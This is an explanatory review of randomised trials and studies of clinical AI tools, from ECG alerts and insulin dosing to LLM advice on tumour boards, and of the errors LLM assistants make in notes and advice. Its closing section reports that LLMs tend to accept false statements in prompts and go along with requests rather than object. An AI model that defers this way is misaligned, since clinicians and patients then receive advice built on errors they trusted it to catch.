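Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. They also judged 92% of 1,000 outputs behind red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. According to the paper's abstract, LLM assistance "was safe".

The AI could still cause rare serious harm even though the trial recorded no related events. If the true rate of serious harm is r, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3 ÷ n. The trial had 4,693 patients in the AI group, so it rules out rates above roughly 1 in 1,560 with 95% confidence. In a hypothetical clinic network with 500,000 visits a year, a rate just under that limit would mean about 320 serious injuries a year. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 patients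 with no related events.

Even that calculation assumes that the reviewers could recognise harm caused by the tool. If an officer misses a diagnosis because AI Consult showed a green tick, the record may not show that the tick contributed. Comparing all deaths and admissions between the groups avoids this judgement, but the result is imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion against reading the trial as proof of equal safety.

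### Tools that predict one thing

Evidence that AI can reduce deaths comes from older and narrower technology than LLMs. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) tested software that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial's main aim was to reduce deaths. In a 2024 article about it, *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol wrote that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published until then had that main aim.

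The trial took place at two hospitals in Taiwan and included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. In the AI group, the software sent the physician a report, with a warning if the patient's risk score exceeded a threshold. About 10% of patients had scores that high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of death over the follow-up period, was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). If the effect is real, the software prevented about one death for every 143 patients.

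The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Those in the AI group also received more intensive care, which could plausibly explain how the warnings saved lives, but the team could not establish the exact mechanism.

Future trials may well find a smaller effect. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6% with 80% power takes about 12,100 patients per group, and this trial had roughly 8,000 per group. Trials that reach significance with too few patients tend to overestimate the effect. One secondary result looks especially inflated. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, or from roughly 19 deaths to two. Lin and colleagues also disclose that 13 of them could profit from use of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

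A large Chinese trial also found a benefit. It tested AI decision support for 21,603 patients with acute ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. AI support was associated with a lower combined rate of further stroke, heart attack or death from vascular disease within three months (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93).

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials, including both of these. Twenty-two found a significant effect on their main measure, but that was mostly a process measure such as time to treatment. Only three used a hard clinical endpoint (death, a new vascular event or recurrence of disease). Only one of the 31 tested an LLM, and that trial's main measure was which assessments specialists preferred.

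Ong's team combined three trials of decision support based on medical images and found that major cardiovascular events fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, a risk ratio of 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96). About 93% of the patients came from the Chinese stroke trial, so the combined result mostly repeats that trial's result. The team rated the certainty of the evidence as low and reported that the result was no longer statistically significant when any one trial was left out. This is partly because their method gives very wide confidence intervals when only two trials remain.

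Reviews of hospital care have found a similar gap between process measures and patient outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other decision support. Eight trials improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse. Two reported fewer deaths, one with a model that predicts sepsis and one with an early-warning system.

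*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies published up to the end of May 2026. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of these, the electrocardiogram trial, randomised patients. Another found that mortality among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the software's alert within three hours. But clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the diagnosis is clear or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival by itself. The review's only LLM study is Goh's 2024 trial on written cases, which had no patient outcomes to measure.

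| Tool | Patients | Outcome | Ratio, with the tool against without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult (general advice) | 9,347 | Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Electrocardiogram alert for risk of death | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Stroke decision support | 21,603 | New vascular event within 3 months | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| Electrocardiogram alert for a weak heart | 13,631 | Death within 30 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17) |

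The ratio for AI Consult is an odds ratio and the others are hazard ratios, but the two measures are close when events are this rare. AI Consult's estimate is about as favourable as those of the two successful tools, though its interval is wider because the trial recorded so few events.

### Why a narrow alert may show an effect sooner

A trial of a narrow tool can need fewer patients than a trial of a general assistant, because the narrow tool's benefit is concentrated in a small group who are likely to come to harm. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 of 10,000 hospital patients. Without it, 150 of the 1,000 would die, and the care it prompts saves 30 of them. Suppose a general assistant also prevents 30 bad outcomes, but among 10,000 clinic patients who would otherwise have had 200. By the same formula, a trial of the alert needs about 2,000 flagged patients per group, while a trial of the assistant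 needs about 31,600 patients per group. Researchers testing the alert would still have to screen about 20,000 patients per group to find enough flagged ones, and run the software silently in the comparison group to learn whom it would have flagged.

A sepsis alert has one obvious response, which is to give antibiotics quickly. Taj and colleagues reviewed a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in which software flagged probable sepsis to the treating clinician and messaged a pharmacist at the same time. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without the alert. The pharmacist's involvement may have mattered as much as the accuracy of the prediction. In another sepsis study, patients got antibiotics faster only when the nurse who received the alert recorded that she would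 notify a physician at once.

General advice rarely affects an outcome so directly. In a single day, AI Consult may suggest recording a missing temperature for one patient, a cheaper antibiotic for another and a repeat blood pressure reading for a third. Each suggestion may be sensible, but each would affect a different outcome, and some of the benefits would take years to appear. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham announcement that much of primary care deals with conditions that need little treatment, so even a meaningful improvement in clinicians' reasoning may hardly change patients' outcomes.

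A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee that a tool will help patients, though. Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an alert for hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5% of hospital patients, but deaths within 30 days were similar, at 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it. Thirty days may be too short for heart failure treatment to make a difference. Taj's team also judged this trial to be at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers had changed the definition of the main outcome. Ong and colleagues found that training practices to use AI stethoscopes did not raise the number of heart failure diagnoses in a British trial covering 1.55 million patients (ratio 0.94, range 0.86 to 1.02).

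A trial of a general assistant could gain some of the advantages of a trial of a narrow one by choosing in advance the patients most likely to benefit. In Penda's 2025 study the software ran silently for the comparison group, so researchers could in principle have compared outcomes between the two groups for patients whose first notes triggered a red warning. Such patients are probably at higher risk than average, and the tool has flagged something urgent in their notes. In the 2026 trial the tool was off for officers in the comparison group, but researchers could still run it on their saved notes to identify similar patients.

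Since June 2026, no comparable trial of an LLM assistant for clinicians seems to have reported results on a patient outcome as its main measure. Clinical Trials Arena describes a trial in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego, in which an LLM gave 66 physicians feedback on their care of patients with sepsis. The trial aimed to raise compliance with recommended sepsis care, a process measure. MedPath lists a randomised trial of LLM support in intensive care that will record deaths within 90 days, but only as a secondary outcome.

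## Whether the assistants help fit treatment to the individual

Personalised advice can mean that a tool uses the patient's details, that its advice changes when those details change, or that patients do better with its advice than under the standard guideline. Only the last of these is a benefit of tailoring.

An assistant that receives the kidney result of the market trader with the painful knee is using her details, but the result may not affect its advice. A researcher can test this by running her record twice, once with normal and once with poor kidney function, and checking whether the ibuprofen warning appears only when kidney function is poor. Ordinary guidelines already tell doctors to avoid ibuprofen in such patients, so an assistant that repeats the rule gives good advice but doesn't improve on the guidelines.

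Advice that varies more can also be worse. Suppose the guideline's first-choice drug works for 60 of every 100 patients, and a tool moves 30 of the 100 to a drug that works for only half of those who take it. The first drug would have worked for 18 of those 30 and the second works for 15, so the number of patients treated successfully falls from 60 to 57.

Most trials compare the tool with usual care, which often falls short of the guideline. A tool can therefore beat usual care just by getting doctors to follow the guideline or adjust a dose on time, without tailoring treatment to the patient. A test of tailoring should instead compare the tool with care that consistently follows the guideline.

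### Risk and response to treatment

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how much it would change the patient's risk, but a risk model does not estimate that change. The change is much harder to learn from data than the risk itself, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

Risk alone can still help a doctor decide whether to treat. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk of stroke by a quarter. It would prevent 50 strokes among 1,000 patients with a baseline risk of 20%, but only 5 among 1,000 patients with a baseline risk of 2%. If the drug also causes a serious bleed in 10 of every 1,000 patients, the high-risk group clearly gains and the low-risk group probably loses.

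The GIFT trial is a real example, though it tested the use of genetic information, not AI, to set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that 10.8% of 808 patients with gene-guided doses had at least one of the bad outcomes the trial counted, compared with 14.7% of 789 patients whose doses were based on clinical details alone. That is a relative reduction of about 27%, or 3.9 fewer patients per 100. Dr Gage, who led the trial, told the journalist Silverman that the absolute benefit in other populations would depend on their baseline rate of adverse events. At a baseline of 3%, the same relative reduction would mean about 0.8 fewer patients per 100 with such an outcome.

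A doctor can't tell from baseline risk which of two drugs will suit a patient better. Suppose two antidepressants each bring remission to 40 of 100 patients. If the same 40 people respond to both, the choice between them makes no difference. If the two groups of 40 don't overlap, giving each patient the drug that works for them would bring remission to 80. In both cases, a trial that compares average remission rates would show 40% for each drug.

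To tell these situations apart, researchers must compare the drugs within different kinds of patient, which takes very large trials. If the patients fall into two equal groups, detecting a difference between the groups' treatment effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Each group's effect is estimated from half the patients, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again.

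Tools that predict risk or suggest diagnoses have been tested more in live care than tools that choose treatments. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine deployed tools, and none was designed to choose between treatments. The electrocardiogram alert that appeared to reduce deaths identified patients in danger, but their physicians chose the treatment.

### Insulin doses in hospital

Insulin dosing is a good test of whether an assistant can tailor treatment, because the right dose varies greatly between patients and its effect can be measured within hours. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. In one group, a machine-learning system that was not an LLM used each patient's glucose results to recommend insulin doses for the next 24 hours. Physicians checked the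 recommendations on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760. In the other group, three endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses.

Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the software was worse than the endocrinologists by more than an agreed margin of 6 points. The software met that standard because the interval excludes a loss that large, but the trial does not show that it was better. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

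The endocrinologists tailored doses too, so the trial tested whether software could match expert tailoring. Software that did so would be valuable in a hospital with no endocrinologist, but all three hospitals in the trial treated these patients in specialist wards. The trial had no third group dosed by a simple written protocol, so it could not show whether either method was better than standard rules. The three endocrinologists also co-wrote the paper and knew that their patients were the comparison group.

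An earlier test, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, followed 16 inpatients for five days without a comparison group. Doctors accepted the software's doses 90.2% of the time. The study can't show that the software improved glucose control, because most patients' glucose would probably fall in hospital under any competent dosing.

Ying's team cites a randomised outpatient trial of d-Nav, software that adjusts insulin every one to four weeks. Patients whose clinicians had d-Nav had better glucose control than those whose clinicians did not. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different technologies, from dose advice to pumps that deliver insulin automatically, so a result for one is weak evidence about another.

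### Choice of antidepressant

PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool for choosing an antidepressant, comes closer to choosing between treatments in a way patients would recognise. According to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, its prediction models combine conventional statistics with machine learning and draw on English primary care records and drug trial data. The tool is not an LLM. Patients and clinicians state their preferences, especially about side effects, and it produces a ranked list of antidepressants for them to discuss.

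The trial randomised 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or usual prescribing. The main outcome was stopping the prescribed drug for any reason within eight weeks. *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that 17% stopped with the tool and 27% without it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88).

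The evidence that patients felt better is weaker. Self-rated depression did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks the average score was 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 without it, on a scale from 0 to 27 where higher is worse. But only 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomised, supplied that score. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug. Psychiatric assessors who did not know this found no significant difference at either time.

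Even the result on stopping treatment does not establish that matching drugs to individuals worked. The two groups received very different drugs. In the PETRUSHKA group, 29% of patients got mirtazapine, 28% escitalopram and 24% vortioxetine, whereas 52% of the comparison group got sertraline. If the drugs common in the PETRUSHKA group are easier to tolerate on average, a clinic could get the same benefit by changing its default prescription. Patients may also have stayed on treatment because someone had asked about their preferences. A trial could separate these explanations from the effect of the prediction model by having the comparison group discuss side effects and choose from a fixed list of well-tolerated drugs.

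Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) summarises an editorial by Gregory Simon, who gives patients' preferences much of the credit. He describes decades of failure to predict who would respond to which antidepressant from clinical features, brain imaging or genes. Asking about preferences adds little cost or delay. *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that gene-guided prescribing brought no improvement in symptoms after three months, but that more patients were in remission by six months.

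Simon and the trial's investigators both suggest that PETRUSHKA helps psychiatrists less, because they already know a wider range of drugs. But psychiatrists treated only 33 of the trial's patients, too few to support much of a conclusion either way. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients whose clinicians used the tool stopped treatment, compared with 66 of 234 whose clinicians did not. Subtracting these figures from the trial's totals gives 5 of 15 with the tool and 3 of 18 without it among psychiatrists' patients.

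### Doses of warfarin

Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so doctors adjust the dose using the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots. Trials usually report the share of time a patient's INR stays in the target range. This measure is closer to a patient outcome than a rating of the prescription, but it does not directly count bleeding or strokes.

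*A Randomized Trial Comparing Standard of Care to Bayesian Warfarin Dose Individualization* (2024) tested NextDose, a web-based calculator, in 240 adults after heart surgery. NextDose uses a pharmacological model of how the body handles warfarin and updates its estimates with the patient's own results. It is neither an LLM nor a typical machine-learning system, so it is a useful benchmark for newer tools. During the first 28 days, patients spent a median of 63% of the time in the therapeutic range with NextDose and 56% with standard care, but chance could explain the difference. Over the whole follow-up, the figures were 74% and 71% (P = 0.04). Clinically relevant minor bleeding was much less common with NextDose (hazard ratio 0.21), though this result was only just significant.

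*AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger gain from software of the same name, which combines a neural network for dosing with remote follow-up and is also not an LLM. The study followed 400 patients in China, half of whom used the software. Among 118 patients from each group, matched on age, illness and other characteristics, median time in range was 81.3% with the software and 48.7% without it.

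However, patients chose their own group. People willing to learn the software may also be better at taking their tablets, and matching cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. AI-WAR users also got reminders, genetic testing and follow-up through one system, while the others found their own hospitals and doctors for blood tests. The two groups had almost the same number of INR tests, so extra testing probably does not explain the gain. Faster and better-organised responses to the results could explain much of it.

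The paper gives little reason to credit the dosing model. The model used during the study came within 20% of the prescribed dose in only 66.6% of cases, and most of its other estimates were too high. A newer model reached 80.3%, but it was run on the records afterwards and did not guide anyone's treatment. The safety figures also need checking. The paper reports adverse events in 9.6% and 19.7% of the matched patients, but its counts of 18 and 37 among 118 patients per group work out at 15% and 31%.

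| Tool | Patients | Comparison | Outcome | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin software | 149 | Senior endocrinologists | Time in glucose range over 5 days | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| PETRUSHKA | 540 | Usual prescribing | Stopped the drug within 8 weeks | 17% | 27% |
| NextDose | 240 | Standard care | Time in INR range, whole follow-up | 74% | 71% |
| AI-WAR (not randomised) | 236 after matching | Standard care | Time in INR range, whole follow-up | 81.3% | 48.7% |

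Most other research on machine learning for warfarin uses existing patient records. Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, found 14 studies from 2022 onwards, 11 of them retrospective. Only three reported any safety outcome, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

One of the largest, *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, trained a model on 22,502 patients from earlier drug trials and tested it on 5,730 from another trial. At medical centres where doctors' doses happened to be closer to the model's, patients stayed in range for longer and had slightly fewer strokes, clots and major bleeds (hazard ratio 0.89, 0.81 to 1.00). This does not show that following the model would help, because well-run centres may both dose more like the model and get better results for other reasons.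 A smaller study, *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact*, projected that the software would have kept 127 past patients in range for no longer than their physicians did.

Randomised trials of digital support in general are more encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the dosing advice. *The Effectiveness of Digital Therapeutics Intervention in Oral Anticoagulation Management* (Guo, You and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 7,237 patients taking blood thinners. Major bleeding was less common with the tools, but time in the target INR range, clots and deaths did not clearly differ. Patients with the tools had more INR tests, so closer monitoring may have prevented some of the bleeding.

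### Watson for Oncology

Many studies have examined AI advice on cancer treatment, but most measure concordance, the share of cases in which the tool's advice matches what doctors chose. They usually compare the tool with a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists who agree on a plan for each patient.

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known example. It read patient records with language software that predated LLMs, and ranked treatments using guidelines and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), a review from Surrey, found 26 studies of Watson, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%.

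Agreement was often easy to achieve. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counted a match if the board's choice fell into either of the first two categories. If a tool lists six treatments and puts four of them in those categories, a board that chose at random from the list would agree with it 67% of the time.

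Disagreement could also reflect local conditions rather than medical judgement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites results from China in which agreement was 79.0% for breast cancer and 96.9% for lung cancer, and economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement. If a patient can't afford the drug that Watson ranked first, the board's cheaper choice may suit that patient better.

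Older tools that follow guideline decision trees often score higher on concordance than Watson did. Wu, Aseem and colleagues report 99% agreement for one of them in prostate cancer. Another, OncoDoc2, was associated with a rise in guideline adherence from 79.2% to 93.4% after French breast cancer teams introduced it. This may well have improved care, but by making treatment more standard. In a Dutch study of a similar tool, boards gave reasons for departing from its advice in six breast cancer cases: unusual tumour features in three, other illnesses in two and entry to a clinical trial in one. Such exceptions count against the tool or the board in a concordance score, although tailoring matters most in these cases.

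### LLMs and tumour boards

Studies of LLMs have mostly used the same method with fewer patients. Wu, Aseem and colleagues ran the search for their review in February 2025, and it includes 15 studies of LLMs, with a median of 20 patients.

Newer studies show that the result depends heavily on the set-up. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one LLM agreed substantially with the board, while a more cautious one agreed much less. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Gemini 2.5, a general model with access to the guidelines, agreed with the board more than MedGemma, a medical model without access. Access to the guidelines may explain part of that gap. If so, the score partly measures how well a model applies a standard document.

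*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found about 60% to 70% agreement between language models and a multidisciplinary board on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases. If naming the same type of treatment counts as agreement, a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with the board 72% of the time.

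*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* also compared ChatGPT's and the board's recommendations with the guideline. Both followed it completely in 17 of 30 cases. ChatGPT was more likely to depart from the guideline when the board did. Both may have recognised a good reason for an exception, or the guideline may have been unclear. The comparison does not show which explanation is right, because it does not establish which plan was better for the patient.

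Agreement with experts can't show that a tool improves on them. Suppose a board chooses the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. Tool A differs from the board only in ten cases that the board got wrong, and chooses the best treatment in each. Tool B differs only in ten cases that the board got right. Both tools agree with the board in 90 cases, but Tool A chooses the best treatment for 90 patients and Tool B for 70.

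| | Agreement with the board | Best treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The board | – | 80 of 100 |
| Tool A | 90% | 90 of 100 |
| Tool B | 90% | 70 of 100 |
| An exact copy of the board | 100% | 80 of 100 |

The two tools have the same concordance although one is much better, and the exact copy scores highest without adding anything. High agreement can still reassure a hospital that a tool rarely gives odd advice. To find out whether the tool improves decisions, researchers have to examine the disagreements, for example by asking specialists to judge both plans without knowing which came from the tool. They would have to randomise cases to boards with and without the tool, and follow the patients, to learn whether it helps patients.

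*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested whether LLM advice changed a tumor board's decisions. The board discussed 17 patients as usual, then read advice from two small LLMs running on local computers and could revise its decision. The models' first choice matched the board's first-line treatment in only 35% and 41% of cases. In one case, however, the board improved its plan because an LLM's advice included a follow-up examination that nobody had done. A measure of concordance would have counted that useful suggestion as a disagreement. One case in 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to 29%, and the study did not test whether the change helped the patient.

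### Preferences, other illnesses and cost

A tumour board's decision is a poor guide to what a patient would prefer unless someone has asked her and told the board. The study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers acknowledges that structured case summaries may leave out patients' preferences.

Of the tools in the four treatment studies, only PETRUSHKA was clearly designed to take account of the patient's preferences. The main outcome in its study reflects those preferences indirectly, since people tend to stop taking drugs whose side effects they dislike. For a direct measure, researchers could ask patients before treatment which side effects they most want to avoid, and later record whether they had them.

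Patients with several illnesses have the most to gain from tailoring, because guidelines for one disease can conflict with those for another. But trials often exclude these patients. The insulin trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease or severe infections. PETRUSHKA takes other medical conditions into account, but the median age of participants in its trial was 35, so many of them probably had few other conditions.

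Affordability gets even less attention. The main results of the four treatment studies do not include what patients paid or whether they went without a drug because of its price. This matters especially for PETRUSHKA, which often recommended vortioxetine, a drug that costs much more than sertraline in many countries. A patient who pays for her own medicines might stop taking the better-tolerated drug when she can no longer afford it.

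## What kinds of errors the assistants make

The labels "omission" and "commission" describe the advice on the screen but not the cause of the error, which affects who can catch it. A clinician can spot a wrong dose by reading the advice, but advice based on a false entry in the record may look sensible. The table sorts errors by what goes wrong and gives invented examples about the market trader with a painful knee and poor kidney function.

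| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | The assistant does not suggest repeating her kidney test |
| A treatment or dose is wrong | It recommends ibuprofen tablets |
| A note or summary contains an invented or altered fact | The summary gives her kidney function as normal |
| The assistant accepts a false statement | An old note wrongly lists an allergy to paracetamol, so the assistant rules it out |
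| The advice does not suit the clinic | It refers her to a physiotherapist in a town that has none |

One error can lead to another. If a summary lists a patient's impaired kidney function as normal, an assistant that works from the summary will probably approve ibuprofen for her.

### Needed actions left out

An LLM generates text that is likely to follow from its prompt, so a note that describes a cold tends to produce advice about colds. If the clinician has not thought of a more serious possibility, the note may contain nothing to steer the model towards it.

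In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o and responded only when a clinician clicked a button. Kenyan physicians reviewed the records of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had asked for detailed advice. In one case, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, although a pregnancy outside the womb can cause such pain and can be fatal.

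Reviewers in the Kenyan study judged 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. In 37 of the 115, about a third, the model had left out an important possible diagnosis. On NOHARM, omissions made up more than three quarters of severe errors. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. The Kenyan figure covers only missing diagnoses, and the reviewers had to notice omissions themselves, whereas NOHARM's grader had a prepared list to check against.

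### Wrong treatments and doses

Of the 115 harmful responses in the Kenyan study, 54 involved an inappropriate medicine, the most common problem, and six contained a wrong or unsafe dose. These were 3.7% and 0.4% of all 1,469 consultations.

One likely cause is that a model learns which treatments usually appear alongside which complaints. If antibiotics often appear in text about coughs, the model may suggest them for a viral cough, which they cannot treat. Agweyu and colleagues describe a clinician who followed harmful advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately.

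A child's dose often depends on weight, so a model may have to calculate it. Suppose a child weighs 8 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, or 120 mg. A model that repeated the 250 mg common for older children in its training data would recommend about twice the right dose. But the model also corrected doses. For a two-year-old with a cold, it prompted the clinician to adjust the amount of cetirizine, an allergy medicine, to suit the child's age.

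The clinicians' own first notes contained more problems than the model's advice did. Reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the notes (37%), including an inappropriate medicine in 272. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because it only commented on a plan that the clinician had worked out in full.

### Missing, invented and altered facts in notes

Every summary has to leave something out, and the model must choose without knowing what the next clinician will need.

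Assistants invent or alter facts in several ways. Speech recognition can confuse words that sound alike. In a cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Models can misread abbreviations. At Penda, GPT-4o read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A model may also fill a field that should stay empty. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that software for hospitals in Taiwan sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. Its developers tried stricter instructions and mandatory checks by nurses, then stopped using the LLM for vital signs and displayed the measured values directly.

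*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured missing and invented content in 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%).

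The team called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that definition, 44% of the invented sentences and 17% of the omissions were major. But there were more omissions overall, so major omissions outnumbered major inventions by 286 to 84. In 56 of the 191 inventions, the note got a negation wrong, such as by saying that a patient had no chest pain when she had described some.

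Small changes to the instructions greatly increased or reduced errors. In one comparison of 25 notes per version, a prompt with more detailed style rules and the option of marking a problem's status as unknown cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. Having the model list the facts before writing the note raised major omissions from 24 to 47 and major inventions from 4 to 25.

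Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than human note-takers, who in an earlier study averaged one error and four omissions per note. But they counted only major errors for their own set-ups and all errors for the humans. With minor omissions included, the two best set-ups left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note, still fewer than the humans' four. The team picked these set-ups for their results on the test consultations, so the set-ups may do worse on new consultations. In the study's preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2024), every author lists Tortus AI as an affiliation, and the baseline prompts came from the team's own product.

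Scribes make similar mistakes in real clinics. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to try a scribe checked 356 drafts from their own visits. They found missing information in 64 drafts (18%) and invented information in 41 (11.5%). In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. The physicians judged the drafts without systematically comparing them with recordings, so they may have missed some errors.

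Newer models seem to invent no more information than doctors do, but they leave out more. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record, DeepSeek-V3.2 1.62 and physicians 0.68. Fabrications averaged 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 respectively, a difference that chance could explain. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch comparison of 292 pairs, clinicians who did not know which version was which rated the AI summaries as less complete but about equally correct.

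A single wrong word in a summary can matter more than a missing paragraph. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe". A cardiologist who relied on that summary might consider replacing the valve too early.

### Wrong answers from records and images

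A tool that searches a patient's record has to find the entry that answers the question, which is difficult when the answer depends on the order of events. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested 14 models on the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. On one question, whether a patient had received other treatment before surgery, the models' accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%.

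The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly. An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and judged that 48 of them, or 2.9% of all answers, contained clinically significant errors. The true rate may be higher because nobody reviewed the answers marked correct. The team had also dropped questions that its expert answered differently when asked again two months later, and these were probably among the hardest.

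In 16 cases, the model answered one version of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on the same question worded differently.

When AI writes a report directly from a medical image, it can miss an abnormality or describe one that isn't there. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-written reports. In a large chest X-ray study, readers marked a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. For false findings, the figures were 11.3% and 9.7%. Huang's team judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

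### False statements accepted as true

An LLM tends to treat the text in its prompt as true. It usually cannot independently check the patient's history, and its training rewards helpful answers, which can make it more likely to go along with a request than to object.

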